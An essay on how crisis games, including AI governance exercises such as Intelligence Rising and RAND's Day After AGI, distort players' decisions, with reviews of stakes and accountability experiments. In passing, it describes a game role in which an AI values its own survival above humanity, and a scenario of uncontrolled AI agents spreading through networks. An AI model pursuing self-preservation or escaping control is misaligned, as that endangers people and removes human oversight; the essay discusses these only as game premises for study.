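# How playing a game changes decisions in AI crisis simulations

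## Crisis games and what counts as an artifact of play

In a crisis game, people play decision-makers responding to an invented emergency. Armed forces have used their own kind, called wargames, for centuries to train officers and test plans, and companies now run similar exercises on cyberattacks and broken supply chains. A tabletop exercise is a simpler form that lasts a few hours and often needs only one person to run it, while a full-scale wargame can take a week to play and a year to prepare. Since 2017, researchers have also built games about advanced AI, in which players act as presidents, company heads or the AI itself.

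Games have given good warnings. In the 1920s and 1930s, games at the US Naval War College repeatedly indicated that the Navy would need bases in the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall islands on the way to the Philippines, and the Navy took years to give up the idea of sailing there directly. Robert Rubel, who chaired the college's wargaming department, recounts this episode in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) and argues that the knowledge games produce is real but conditional. Players suffer no real losses, may want to win, and know roughly when the game will end. Some of what they do results from these conditions and would not happen in a real emergency.

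Rubel borrows the designer Peter Perla's definition of a wargame as a simulation without actual forces in which events and the players' decisions affect each other. The players' effect on events matters most. If their decisions can't change what happens next, they are having a discussion, which wargamers disparagingly call a BOGSAT, or "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table."

### One turn of a game

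Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to advanced AI, is an example of the loop. Three people might play Alphabet, Google's parent company. A turn starts with a briefing in which the facilitator, who runs the game, describes the state of the world to all the teams, including which AI products exist and what trouble they are causing. The three players then talk privately. In the opening round, they have ten minutes to get into character and agree on a strategy, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that brief the players. They may also bargain with other teams.

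Each team then chooses two policy actions for the turn, which the players describe in their own words. At least one must be public. For example, Alphabet could openly found a safety institute with the US government and secretly try to lure researchers away from Tencent, the Chinese technology company. Teams also assign their own AI researchers to projects. All teams commit at the same time, without knowing one another's choices for that turn (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*).

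The facilitator then adjudicates, which means deciding what the actions lead to. They roll several six-sided dice and count each five or six as a success. Each die has a one-in-three chance of success, so if one success were enough, an action with three dice would succeed with probability 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent. The facilitator still has to judge on the spot how many researchers leave Tencent, whether Tencent finds out, and what Beijing does about it.

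Finally, the facilitator narrates the new situation. Two years have passed in the game. Alphabet has more talent, and a new language product has added a point to its budget. The score for global stability, which began at 7 out of 10, has fallen to 6 because nobody dealt with a wave of automated propaganda. This narration is also the briefing for the next turn, so anything in it, including mistakes, affects every later choice.

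### Rubel's game artifacts

Rubel warns of "game artifacts," which he defines as "defects of simulation that corrupt a game's cause-and-effect relationships." In his simplest example, an umpire looks up a battle in the wrong table of weapons effects and announces the wrong losses, and the players plan their next move around a result that the game's own rules did not produce. Or a display fault shows an enemy unit far from its true position. Rubel does not excuse that fault as the fog of war, even though real commanders misplace the enemy too. An error is part of the situation when players guess wrong because their scouts saw nothing, but not when it comes from a software fault that no designer intended.

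Players can also make a game flawed. Wargamers tacitly assume that players will make the best decisions they can. Those decisions may turn out badly, since one side has to lose, but they must not be capricious or negligent. Rubel lists ways this assumption can fail. To keep the game on course, umpires may forbid a reasonable move by the team playing the enemy, and the team then becomes cynical and stops trying. Players may not know the doctrine the game is supposed to examine. He also claims that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake.

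Such artifacts are hard to find afterwards, because umpires rarely identify them at the time. The difficulty depends partly on how the game is adjudicated. In what Rubel calls a rigidly assessed game, fixed rules and tables determine every result, so an analyst can trace an outcome back to the choices behind it. In a freely assessed game, the umpires use judgment, and sometimes they decide what situation the next move requires and then work out what must have happened to bring it about. Rubel values free games for exposing flaws in a plan, but he would not use one to learn who would win. The AI games with opposing teams rely heavily on free assessment, even when they use dice.

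In the college's Global War Game of 2000, an artifact of play affected the conclusions of the official report. A small cell of experts played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, made quick and aggressive decisions. Their decisions let the commanders below them strike first and win by a wide margin, and the report praised the speed of command that computer networks had made possible. Rubel, who had watched the game, thought the leadership's play was too unrealistic to support that conclusion.

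Luck can do similar damage. In a game that Rubel's students designed, a weak fleet scored a hit only on a one or a two on a ten-sided die, but five rolls in a row were hits. The probability of that is 0.2⁵, about three in ten thousand. Such a result would matter little over a thousand replays, but most games are played once, and the fluke then dominates accounts of the game. In Intelligence Rising, a die roll usually helps decide how the world fares at the end, according to an earlier version of the paper (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024). Whether humanity survived a given session is therefore weak evidence of anything. The players' choices before the roll are better evidence, provided that they would have made the same choices outside the game.

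### A working definition

Rubel's category takes in wrong tables and broken displays along with human choices. To ask how play changes decisions, a narrower measure is more useful. Pick an action, such as releasing an AI system before its safety tests are complete. The artifact of play is the difference between how often a person takes that action in the game and how often the same person, with the same role and the same information, would take it for real:

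artifact = P(action in the game) − P(action in reality), for the same person, role and information.

If someone would release the untested system in seven out of ten games but only four out of ten real cases, the artifact is +30 percentage points. If the figures were reversed, it would be −30. Perla had a related idea, that a valid game represents real problems and not "artificial ones generated only by the gaming environment." *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) takes up this idea in its catalog of the ways professional wargames fail.

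The artifact of play is the difference between what a player chooses in the game and what the same player would choose in a real crisis. It is separate from the effect of casting, which is the difference between what the player and the real office-holder would each choose in a real crisis. For example, a student who plays the president may choose differently from a president simply because the student has never governed. Weuve and colleagues observe that players in roles far above their experience drift toward decisions at the level they know and lose sight of the wider consequences. A policymaker usually wants to know how far a choice in the game is from the office-holder's real choice, which is the sum of the two differences. Expert players reduce the effect of casting but not necessarily the artifact of play.

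Both frequencies in the formula are hard to obtain, in the game's case mainly because records are poor. Stephen Downes-Martin, a co-author of *Wargame Pathologies*, estimates that 90 percent of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless somebody captures it immediately. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, for which the facilitators had filled in 17 record forms, covering 40 percent of the sessions.

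Researchers usually can't observe how players would decide in the real crisis, because the crisis is invented. If a similar one does occur, it happens once, to other people with different knowledge. Even a player who later faced the same crisis would remember playing the game, which is the point of training games. Researchers can therefore study the gap between game decisions and real ones only indirectly. They can compare smaller choices that people make both hypothetically and with real consequences, or change one feature of a game and see whether behavior changes.

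Games can also make players more cautious than they would be in a real crisis. Weuve and colleagues report that players often change their behavior when they think officials from their own service or agency are watching, and that knowing who will read the report can also change it. Organizers of most professional military games therefore promise not to attribute remarks to individuals. Players may also be unwilling to go against the norms of their command or country, even when the scenario gives them reason to. For example, a naval officer could well defend a plan in front of the admiral who wrote it, even if the officer might abandon that plan in a real war.

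Some of this inhibition is realistic, because real officials also have superiors and audiences. Being watched creates an artifact only when observers of the game affect a player differently than the people watching the real decision would. Some players may become bolder in a game and others more timid, so a group's average can match reality even when hardly anyone is behaving as they would in a real crisis.

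### What the scenario assumes, what the rules reward, what play does

A choice in a game can come from the scenario, the rules, or the experience of playing, and these three sources are easy to confuse. The team that releases an untested AI system may have been told in the briefing that a hostile rival would release its own within days. In that case the scenario largely explains the choice, and the same people might act the same way in a world that matched the briefing. The rules may instead give victory to whoever finishes first, and the team is trying to win. Or it may be the last round of a long afternoon and someone wants to see what will happen, in which case playing the game has changed how the players decide.

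The scenario's assumptions cancel out of the formula because the information is the same on both sides of the subtraction. A scenario can still be wrong and badly mislead a government, but that is a dispute about forecasts of technology or politics. In Intelligence Rising, for example, the designers set technical progress faster than their own median estimates so that players would conclude that progress might outrun what they expected. The designers later judged the faster pace to have been surprisingly accurate. They also built the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. When governments in the game then struggle to keep up, the result partly reflects the designers' own assumption.

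The rewards in a game's rules imitate real incentives. Officials don't earn points of "soft power" for good speeches, but the points stand for something real, and companies do profit from reaching a market early. A scoring rule produces an artifact to the extent that its incentive is stronger than the real one or favors different decisions. Play can also affect players without any scoring rule, for example by making them indifferent to imaginary casualties or eager to please the facilitator. Both these effects and the distortions caused by the rules are artifacts of play, but a bad forecast in the briefing is not.

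In practice, the categories overlap. Weuve and colleagues split a wargame into ten elements, from objectives and models to infrastructure and audience. They put victory conditions under the scenario, although these clearly also work as rewards. Facilitators belong to every category, because they present the scenario, interpret the rules and react to the players' facial expressions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three people who ran their 43 games had also helped design them, and that in doing both jobs they pushed the stories in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly.

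### Three AI games

Intelligence Rising grew out of a three-person role-play in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge took part and then developed the idea with colleagues. At first the players could attempt anything and an expert narrated the result. A structured version followed in 2019, and the later online edition added formal victory conditions. Two teams now play states, normally the United States and China, and two play technology firms.

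A team can win by holding one of its four scores (hard power, soft power, cyber power or budget) three points above the next highest for a full turn. It can also win by safely developing a "transformative" technology, meaning either artificial general intelligence, which the game treats as a goal-driven agent, or a broad collection of AI services with comparable effects on society. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team builds such a technology without sufficient safety measures. Every second turn, or every four years in game time, a die roll and factors such as unemployment and foreign interference decide a US presidential election.

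According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page, a session lasts about four hours and covers ten to fourteen game years. At two years a turn, that is five to seven turns, though the players' slides give four to six. Most sessions have eight to twelve players, from university students to staff of AI companies.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, runs an exercise with more roles and a much slower clock. The forecast has AI speeding up its own development and becoming superhuman by the end of 2027, and the game assumes the same pace. The AI researcher Steven Adler described a session in June 2025 with a dozen players, whose roles included a US president, a chief of staff and one man representing the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the players pursued their characters' goals under a facilitator from the project. Other groups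 have borrowed the format. Sentient Futures, which works on AI and animals, ran the exercise once unchanged and then adapted it into a three-hour, four-round game about the animal movement.

Adler played the AI, whose values were set by a dice roll at the start. It was not evil, but it would put its own survival above the good of humanity if it had to choose. The working definition does not apply to this role, because no human will ever be a superhuman AI and so the definition's second frequency does not exist. Adler also says that his plans were probably worse than a superintelligence's would be. A person's play as the AI can show how its moves might strain the other players, but it is very weak evidence of what an AI would do.

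The Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence) exercises run by RAND, the American research organization, have no rival teams. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which ten to sixteen people play for two hours as a single group. They act as senior members of the US National Security Council, with the facilitator as National Security Advisor, and recommend a course of action to the president. The role-play is light, in that players represent the interests of their office without imitating anyone who has held it.

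In the scenario Robot Insurgency, the first turn opens with a vast cyberattack of unknown origin that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, the group learns that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are spreading through the world's digital systems. The mix of participants varied widely across the four runs. Nine of the twelve participants in the third run were junior analysts, while all eleven in the fourth were current or former government principals or staff.

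| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project exercise | RAND Day After AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Usually 8–12, in four teams | About 12, in individual roles | 10–16, in one group |
| Opponents | Rival states and firms | Characters with conflicting goals, including the AI | No opposing team |
| Turns | About 4–7, two years each | 30-minute rounds, a few months each | 2, one week apart in Robot Insurgency |
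| Aim | Stated victory and collective-loss conditions | Each character's own goals | Advice to the president |
| What sets the next situation | Players' actions, dice and the facilitator's judgment | Players' choices within a fixed pace of AI progress | A script written in advance |
| Use of dice | Results of actions, elections, safety of the final system | The AI's initial values | None |

Nothing RAND's players decide alters the second turn, so the game lacks half of the loop in Perla's definition. This hardly matters for RAND's purpose, which was to learn which questions, capabilities and plans officials would turn to in such a crisis. But it affects how to interpret an aggressive recommendation. A Tencent team that attacks Alphabet in the final round of Intelligence Rising may be trying to stop a rival from winning. A RAND participant who urges retaliation against China has no score to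 protect and no opposing player, but also will not find out if the retaliation fails.

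## Choices with nothing real to lose

If a player's retaliation fails in a crisis game, nobody gets hurt and the player goes home as planned. To find out how much this matters, researchers have compared small hypothetical choices with the same choices made for real money or real pain. Economists have mostly used gambles and bargaining, and psychologists have used electric shocks. These experiments come as close as anything to measuring how playing a game changes decisions, but most of them compare two groups of people, not the same person in both conditions.

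### Gambles

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave people a menu of ten choices between a safe lottery and a risky one. The safe lottery paid either $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one either $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the higher prize was one in ten in the first row and rose by a tenth with each row until the higher prize was certain. Most people choose the safe lottery in the early rows and then switch to the risky one, and the row where they switch shows how much they dislike risk.

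When the higher prize has a probability of 0.4, the safe lottery pays an average of 0.4 × $2.00 + 0.6 × $1.60 = $1.76, and the risky one pays 0.4 × $3.85 + 0.6 × $0.10 = $1.60. At 0.5, the averages are $1.80 and about $1.98. So a person who cares only about the average switches to the risky lottery in the fifth row, and anyone who switches later is giving up some average winnings for safety.

Holt and Laury then multiplied every prize by 20, 50 or 90. At the largest scale, the safe lottery paid $180 or $144 and the risky one paid $346.50 or $9. People became much more cautious when these larger prizes were real, but when the prizes were hypothetical, they chose roughly as they had for a few dollars.

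Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, pointed out a flaw in the original experiment. With few exceptions, participants went through the menus in the same order: small real prizes, then large hypothetical ones, then large real ones. Someone who has just gambled for $3.85 may approach $77 differently from someone who hasn't. Harrison and colleagues varied the order and found that making the small choices first magnified the effect of the larger prizes.

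In a reply published the same year, Holt and Laury reported a new version of the experiment in which each person saw only one menu. The prizes were either real or hypothetical, and either at the original scale or 20 times larger. People were still more cautious with large real prizes than with small ones, while increasing the size of hypothetical prizes still made no such difference. The effect therefore exists, though the 2002 figures probably exaggerate it. Other experimenters have found little or no difference between real and hypothetical gambles, so it would be unwise to rely on any particular estimate of the effect's size.

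### Unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and another accepts or refuses. If the second person refuses, both get nothing, so refusing punishes a greedy proposer at the refuser's own expense. Many people refuse low offers when the sum is small.

Lisa Cameron ran the game in Indonesia in the 1990s with stakes of up to three times what the average participant spent in a month. Proposers offered roughly the same share as they did for small sums, but responders were more willing to accept a given share. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Steffen Andersen, Seda Ertaç and colleagues reported an experiment in northeast India with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth months of local income. Earlier experiments had produced too few low offers to show how people respond to them, so this one encouraged proposers to offer less. Refusals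 became rarer as the stakes rose and almost disappeared at the highest stakes.

Both experiments used real money throughout, so they compare small stakes with large ones and don't test imaginary stakes. They are still relevant to games in which states threaten and punish each other. If people punish more freely when they have little to lose, a team with nothing to lose may reject a humiliating treaty, or retaliate even when that would ruin its country, more often than a real government would.

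### Effort and reasoning errors

Other behavior hardly depends on the stakes. In 1999, Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that paid participants nothing, a little or a lot. Most often, payment made no difference to average performance. It helped in tasks where more effort improves results, such as remembering items or doing dull clerical work. Payment also tended to make people less generous and less willing to take risks. But Camerer and Hogarth knew of no replicated experiment in which higher pay alone eliminated violations of rational choice.

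The pay may never have been high enough to matter. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 college students in Nairobi, where a research budget could fund very large stakes. Some students answered with no incentive, others for ordinary laboratory pay, and others for a hundred times as much, which was more than a month's income. The tasks covered four well-known errors: ignoring base rates, anchoring on an irrelevant number, trusting a wrong first intuition, and failing to think through what follows from each possible case.

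When very large sums of money were at stake, students took 40 percent longer to answer. Their answers improved slightly or not at all, and any improvement came mostly from relying a little less on intuition. The money did not come close to eliminating the error in any of the four tasks. The students tried harder, but most still lacked the method they needed to answer correctly.

Base-rate neglect is the easiest of the four errors to imagine in an AI crisis. Suppose that a rogue AI causes one in twenty large network failures, and that a detector flags 90 percent of those cases but also 10 percent of ordinary failures. Then 4.5 percent of all failures are caused by a rogue AI and flagged, while 9.5 percent are ordinary and flagged. A flagged failure therefore has about a one-in-three chance (4.5 / 14) of being the work of a rogue AI. A player who hears "90 percent" and prepares for war is making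 a serious mistake, but Enke and colleagues' results suggest that the player would probably do the same if the stakes were real. Playing a game leaves errors like this almost unchanged, so a game can expose them well.

### Hurting someone for money

The best-known experiment on hypothetical and real harm suggests the opposite of Rubel's intuitive claim that players are more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake.

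In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each participant £20 and told them that another volunteer would receive twenty painful electric shocks. Before each shock, the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken it, and the full £1 canceled it. At the end, a random draw multiplied the remaining money by up to ten, so a person who spent nothing could leave with £200. Participants had met the other volunteer and felt a mild sample shock, and they watched each shock on what they believed was a live video feed. The volunteer was working with the researchers, and the video was a recording of earlier shocks.

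Twenty people made these choices for real and kept £12.52 on average. Another 26 read a short description, imagined themselves in the experiment and kept an average of £1.53. The researchers had also described both versions to 88 other people and asked which group would do more harm, and 74 percent wrongly expected people to be gentler when the shocks were real. So intuitions about which way an artificial setup shifts people's choices can be wrong, including those of experienced game designers.

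Part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers posed the question. Readers of the written version made one decision, whether to spend the £20 and stop all the shocks or keep it. The reported average and standard deviation (£5.43) are exactly what would result if two of the 26 readers kept everything and the other 24 kept nothing. The people choosing for real made twenty separate decisions on a sliding scale, so someone who spent 80p each time, reducing every shock considerably, would still have kept £4.

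A follow-up study made the scenario more detailed but kept the choices hypothetical. In one version, 63 people read a longer description. In another, 18 people worked through all twenty decisions on a computer. A further 15 did the same after meeting the other volunteer and feeling the sample shock, though they knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. People kept more money as the versions became more detailed, and the average in the most detailed version was almost identical to the average when the choices were real.

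With only fifteen people, a difference of £3 in either direction can't be ruled out, assuming their choices varied about as much as those of the real group. But that is small compared with the original gap of £11. The readers seem to have been so generous more because the written story gave little detail than because their choices had no consequences. FeldmanHall and colleagues suggest that people who have little to go on fall back on the rule that one shouldn't hurt others, and that money influences them more as the situation becomes concrete.

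A crisis game lies somewhere between the short description and the most detailed version. Its players have a room full of people, a sequence of decisions and a running account of the results. But they read about the 26 deaths in RAND's Los Angeles scenario, and about an AI company's profits, as lines in a briefing. Whichever the game makes more vivid will probably influence their decisions more than it should.

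### Hurting one to spare several

Officials in an emergency more often have to choose between harms than get a chance to profit from harm. Psychologists study such choices with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a version with live animals. Students at Ghent University entered a room with two wired cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenters told them that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. No mice were shocked, and the experimenters explained this afterwards.

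Of the 192 students who stood in front of the cages, 16 percent let the timer run out. Of the 83 who only read about the same situation, 34 percent said they would. So students were more willing to cause harm directly to reduce the total harm when the mice were in front of them. Neither "more aggressive" nor "more cautious" describes this change well. The equivalent in a crisis game would be a player who can't bring himself to shut down a hospital's network to stop an AI from spreading, but would do it in reality.

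The students in the laboratory only half believed that their choice was real, since on average they were 55 percent sure that there would be no shocks. They still felt very uncomfortable, and the results were similar whether or not the analysis took their doubts into account. Bostyn and colleagues note that virtual-reality trolley problems, in which nobody is in danger, have also made people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. This too suggests that vividness may matter as much as consequences.

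In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) tested trolley problems with economic harms instead of deaths. More people acted when real donations were at stake than said they would act in the standard trolley story. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* (2022) notes that realism need not be the cause of this difference. Losing a donation is also a much milder harm than being killed.

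### Do hypothetical answers predict anything?

The Ghent students had also rated ten written dilemmas. Among those who only read about the mice, people who approved of sacrificing one to save many were more likely to say they would press the button. Each extra point on a five-point scale roughly doubled the odds (an odds ratio of 2.14). Among those who faced the cages, the odds ratio was 1.35, which could easily have been due to chance. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behavior.

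This went further than the data allowed. Showing that reality weakens the link requires comparing the two odds ratios, and Evans and Brandt (2019) reanalyzed the data with that comparison in mind in *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*. From the published figures, the difference is 0.46 in log odds with a standard error of about 0.50, so it could well be chance too. The timing also differed, since the readers answered the mouse question right after the ten dilemmas, when it was easy to be consistent, while the others came to the laboratory one or two weeks later. Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* that their real-life group was large enough to have at least a 97 percent chance of detecting a link as strong as the readers'. That is a good argument that the real-life link is weaker than an odds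 ratio of 2.14, but not that it is absent.

Later work supports a modest link between hypothetical answers and real behavior. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues put 794 people in front of human volunteers who received real shocks. Two of the volunteers would be shocked unless the participant walked up to a third and pressed a button on that person's shoulder. Participants' answers to traditional dilemmas two weeks earlier moderately predicted what they did. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in his essay on the experiment, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

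Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested a much longer interval. He gave new trolley problems to 301 people who had answered hypothetical ones four to five years earlier. In the new problems, the trolley destroyed other participants' $1 bonuses. People who had consistently chosen the smaller loss in the hypothetical dilemmas were more likely to do so with the bonuses, and people who had once stood by when acting would have saved more lives were more likely to stand by again. The stakes were tiny, and Dickinson describes the results of the mouse experiments, which Bostyn's group repeated in 2025, as mixed. Even so, mood is unlikely to explain a link that lasted at least four years and held when the stakes changed from lives to dollars.

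None of this removes the artifact. Hypothetical answers can correctly show who is more likely to act and still give a badly wrong estimate of how many people will. A game might therefore show fairly well which of two officials is more hawkish while overstating or understating how hawkish both are.

In the second round of the experiment with human volunteers, participants faced the same decision again after watching the shocks. About a third switched, mainly to share the pain fairly. Some said that a lone victim had it worse than two people suffering together, and others wanted to leave the matter to fate. Players in a crisis game also make repeated decisions, but they only hear about the suffering their last decision caused. It is an open question whether hearing about suffering changes the next choice as much as seeing it does.

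### From the laboratory to the crisis game

If the laboratory results carried over unchanged, crisis games would distort different decisions in different directions.

| Kind of choice | What real or larger stakes do | Evidence | What a game would then show too much of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling for a gain | Make people more cautious | Holt and Laury | Bold gambles, such as a surprise attack |
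| Punishing at one's own cost | Makes refusals rarer | Cameron; Andersen and colleagues | Ruinous retaliation |
| Giving up a gain to spare others | Makes people more selfish | FeldmanHall and colleagues | Self-sacrifice |
| Harming one to spare several | Makes people readier to act | Bostyn and colleagues | Inaction |
| Working on a problem | Makes people take longer | Enke and colleagues | Hasty answers |
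| Common reasoning errors | Changes little | Enke and colleagues | Neither more nor fewer errors |

Most important decisions in AI games belong in several rows at once. For example, a team may be able to release an AI system before its safety tests are complete. The release is a gamble, so players should attempt it more often than real executives would. But it also endangers strangers for profit, which people did more readily when the money was real. A player representing Alphabet has no stock options or impatient investors, and so loses no money by delaying. The laboratory evidence therefore doesn't settle whether players release untested systems too often or too rarely, and citing only the gambling experiments or only the shock experiments predetermines the answer. Points and victory conditions complicate the comparison further by giving players a substitute for the missing profit.

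A month's income in Nairobi or $346.50 in an American laboratory is trivial beside a war or the loss of control over AI, which makes it hard to apply these experiments to a real crisis. People in the gambling experiments became more cautious as the real prizes grew. If that trend continues, decisions in a game and in a real crisis might differ far more than any decisions compared in a laboratory. The trend might also level off at very high stakes, because even a president in a real crisis probably can't feel that ten million deaths are ten times as bad as one million.

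The type of stake differs too. Holt and Laury's lotteries offered only gains, so the worst result was a small prize. Leaders in a crisis often choose among losses, and people who face a certain loss will often gamble to avoid it. Experiments on winning money are therefore weak evidence about how a government will act when it expects to fall behind permanently. The participants also kept what they won, whereas officials gamble mostly with other people's lives and money. Officials risk their own positions and reputations only if someone will hold them to account.

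All these experiments recorded individuals' choices, while players in Intelligence Rising and RAND's exercise decide in groups. A colleague may catch the base-rate mistake that people still made with a month's income at stake, or a group may agree to a gamble that none of its members would have taken alone. We can't tell from these experiments which is more common. The experiments also gave exact odds for each gamble, while players have to guess how a rival or an AI will respond, and they may guess differently when they have nothing real to lose.

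Finally, players in a crisis game do have their reputations to lose. The current and former officials who played RAND's Robot Insurgency may well meet again at work, where someone who casually recommended bombing a foreign data center could be remembered for it. FeldmanHall and colleagues asked some of the participants whose choices had real consequences whether they had felt watched, and found no clear link between their answers and how much money they kept. But only fifteen people answered, and their careers did not depend on the experimenter's opinion.

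Concern for reputation can make a game less realistic as well as more. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that a wish to look virtuous may influence hypothetical answers more than real behavior. When a choice has no other consequences, the main thing left to care about is how it looks to the people present. An official in a real crisis has to weigh that against the deaths that a good-looking decision might cause, but in a game the same official can choose whatever the others present will admire, whether that is restraint among diplomats or toughness among officers.

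## Aggression and restraint when no one answers for the outcome

A player who recommends bombing a foreign data center may lose the respect of a few colleagues, but can't lose an election or go to prison for it. Rubel claims that this is partly why players are more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake. He adds that players have no "tomorrow" to provide for after the last move, and that many games have no subordinate commanders "screaming bloody murder" when a player puts them in needless danger. In Cold War games, players on the American side often lost their amphibious groups by leaving them exposed. A real amphibious group carries a couple of thousand marines, and its commander would have objected before the enemy found it.

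The example shows carelessness more than aggression. The players probably never decided to gamble with the marines; they had other things to think about, and nobody reminded them. A subordinate who protests also provides information, so having someone play the amphibious commander might solve much of the problem, even though the marines would still be imaginary. Rubel gives no figures for how often players lost these ships or acted too aggressively. His claim is an experienced practitioner's impression, and the records of other games only partly support it.

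### Who has to agree

Suppose a US president wants to cripple the computers on which Tencent trains its AI. Government lawyers would first have to decide whether the attack is a covert action or a military operation. For a covert action, US law requires the president to sign a written finding and inform the congressional intelligence committees. For a military operation, the president can leave the decision to the Secretary of Defense, but the Pentagon must notify Congress of a sensitive cyber operation within 48 hours. Intelligence agencies may object that the attack would reveal how they get into Chinese networks, and diplomats may warn that Beijing will retaliate. Officers at US Cyber Command then have to carry out the order, but they have a duty to refuse it if it is clearly unlawful.

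If the head of Alphabet wanted to do the same thing, nobody at the company could lawfully approve it, because breaking into another firm's computers is a crime. The engineers who did the work could go to prison, and any of them could report the plan.

In Intelligence Rising, the attack needs only the agreement of the two or three people on the team.

| | US president | Head of a US company | Team in Intelligence Rising |
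|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approve the attack | The president, or the Secretary of Defense for some military operations | Nobody lawfully can | The players on the team |
| Who can object or refuse | Lawyers, intelligence agencies, diplomats, the officers who would carry it out | Lawyers, directors, the engineers who would do the hacking | Teammates, and the facilitator if the action is implausible |
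| Who can punish it afterwards | Congress, voters, China | Prosecutors, directors, shareholders, China | Rival teams, until the game ends |

Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, noticed the same gap in three crisis games at RAND. They wrote that decisions in a game face little of the resistance, undercutting and obfuscation that even a president's decisions sometimes face. RAND's recent Day After AGI exercises partly fill the gap, because the participant playing the Secretary of State can object to the one playing the Secretary of Defense, but nobody has to carry out what the group recommends.

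Leaders can be punished for restraint as well as for aggression. In his memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy recalls telling his brother that Congress would have impeached him if he had not acted against the Soviet missiles, and the president agreed. Someone playing President Kennedy in a game can't be impeached, so waiting is easier. Shareholders might sue a chief executive over a criminal attack on Tencent, but they might also demand a replacement if Tencent took the lead. A game removes both the pressure to act and the pressure to hold back, and which one matters more depends on the decision.

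### What having to justify a choice does

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation of having to justify a decision to people who can reward or punish it. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on how it affects judgment. They concluded that people are most likely to think hard and criticize their own reasoning if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. This also depends on the audience being well informed, caring about accuracy, having a legitimate reason to ask, and being more interested in how people reached the decision than in how it turned out.

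Few real audiences are like this. When people know what the audience thinks, they tend to move toward its opinion, which saves them the trouble of thinking. When they have already committed themselves, they look for arguments that they were right. Philip Tetlock found both patterns in the 1980s, in experiments where students wrote down their thoughts on issues such as capital punishment. Students who expected to justify themselves to a stranger of unknown politics considered more sides of the issue. Those who knew the stranger was liberal or conservative shifted their stated views in that direction.

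The effect of accountability also depends on the type of error. It reduces mistakes caused by inattention, but it doesn't teach people the right method if they lack it, just as the offer of a month's income didn't teach it to Enke and colleagues' students. It makes some errors worse, because people who have to justify a prediction pay more attention to all the information in front of them, including details that don't bear on the answer. A president's advisers, who expect to testify about what they knew, may therefore give irrelevant intelligence reports more weight than players would.

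In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) tested staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, a setup similar to a crisis game. Accountability could lead them to emphasize what the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information. In a later review, Hall (2015) cites studies linking accountability to wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more age stereotyping. Tetlock told Julie Beck of The Atlantic that accountability virtually always influences decisions, but not always for the better.

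The effect of removing accountability depends on whom the leader would have answered to. A president whose voters want revenge may be calmer in a game than in a real crisis, while one whose generals and lawyers advise restraint may be more aggressive. The effect also depends on the stage of the conflict. Leaders who have publicly defended a failing war have a strong motive to continue it, but a player who started the same war forty minutes ago can drop it with little embarrassment. Games may therefore show more reckless first moves than real crises do, and less stubbornness afterwards.

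Players still answer to somebody, because most games end with a discussion in which they explain their choices to people whose opinions they may already know.

### Officials who would not use nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of Rubel's claim, since using them is the most aggressive act available in a military game. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examines the records of 26 political-military games that the US government held between 1958 and 1972. The players, who included senior political and military leaders, were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even though no one would have died.

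*Article Review 120* (Ludvik 2019) also lists the reasons for restraint that players gave in the game records. They mentioned fear of retaliation in twelve games, the lack of any military need in nine, and damage to reputation in eight. They raised ethical objections in only three games and worried about setting a precedent in one. The designers of the game DETEX tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but players still didn't see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks.

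Ludvik admires Pauly's study but doubts some of its details. Refusing to use nuclear weapons is surprising only if the scenario gives players a reason to use them, and the published descriptions are often too short to tell. The first game in the set is listed only as a "Poland crisis." If Soviet troops were putting down a revolt in Poland while NATO watched, as it had in Hungary in 1956, restraint would not be surprising. Ludvik also finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. In one 1972 game, players feared escalation and also saw no real role for nuclear weapons in such limited fighting, but Pauly counted only the fear of escalation.

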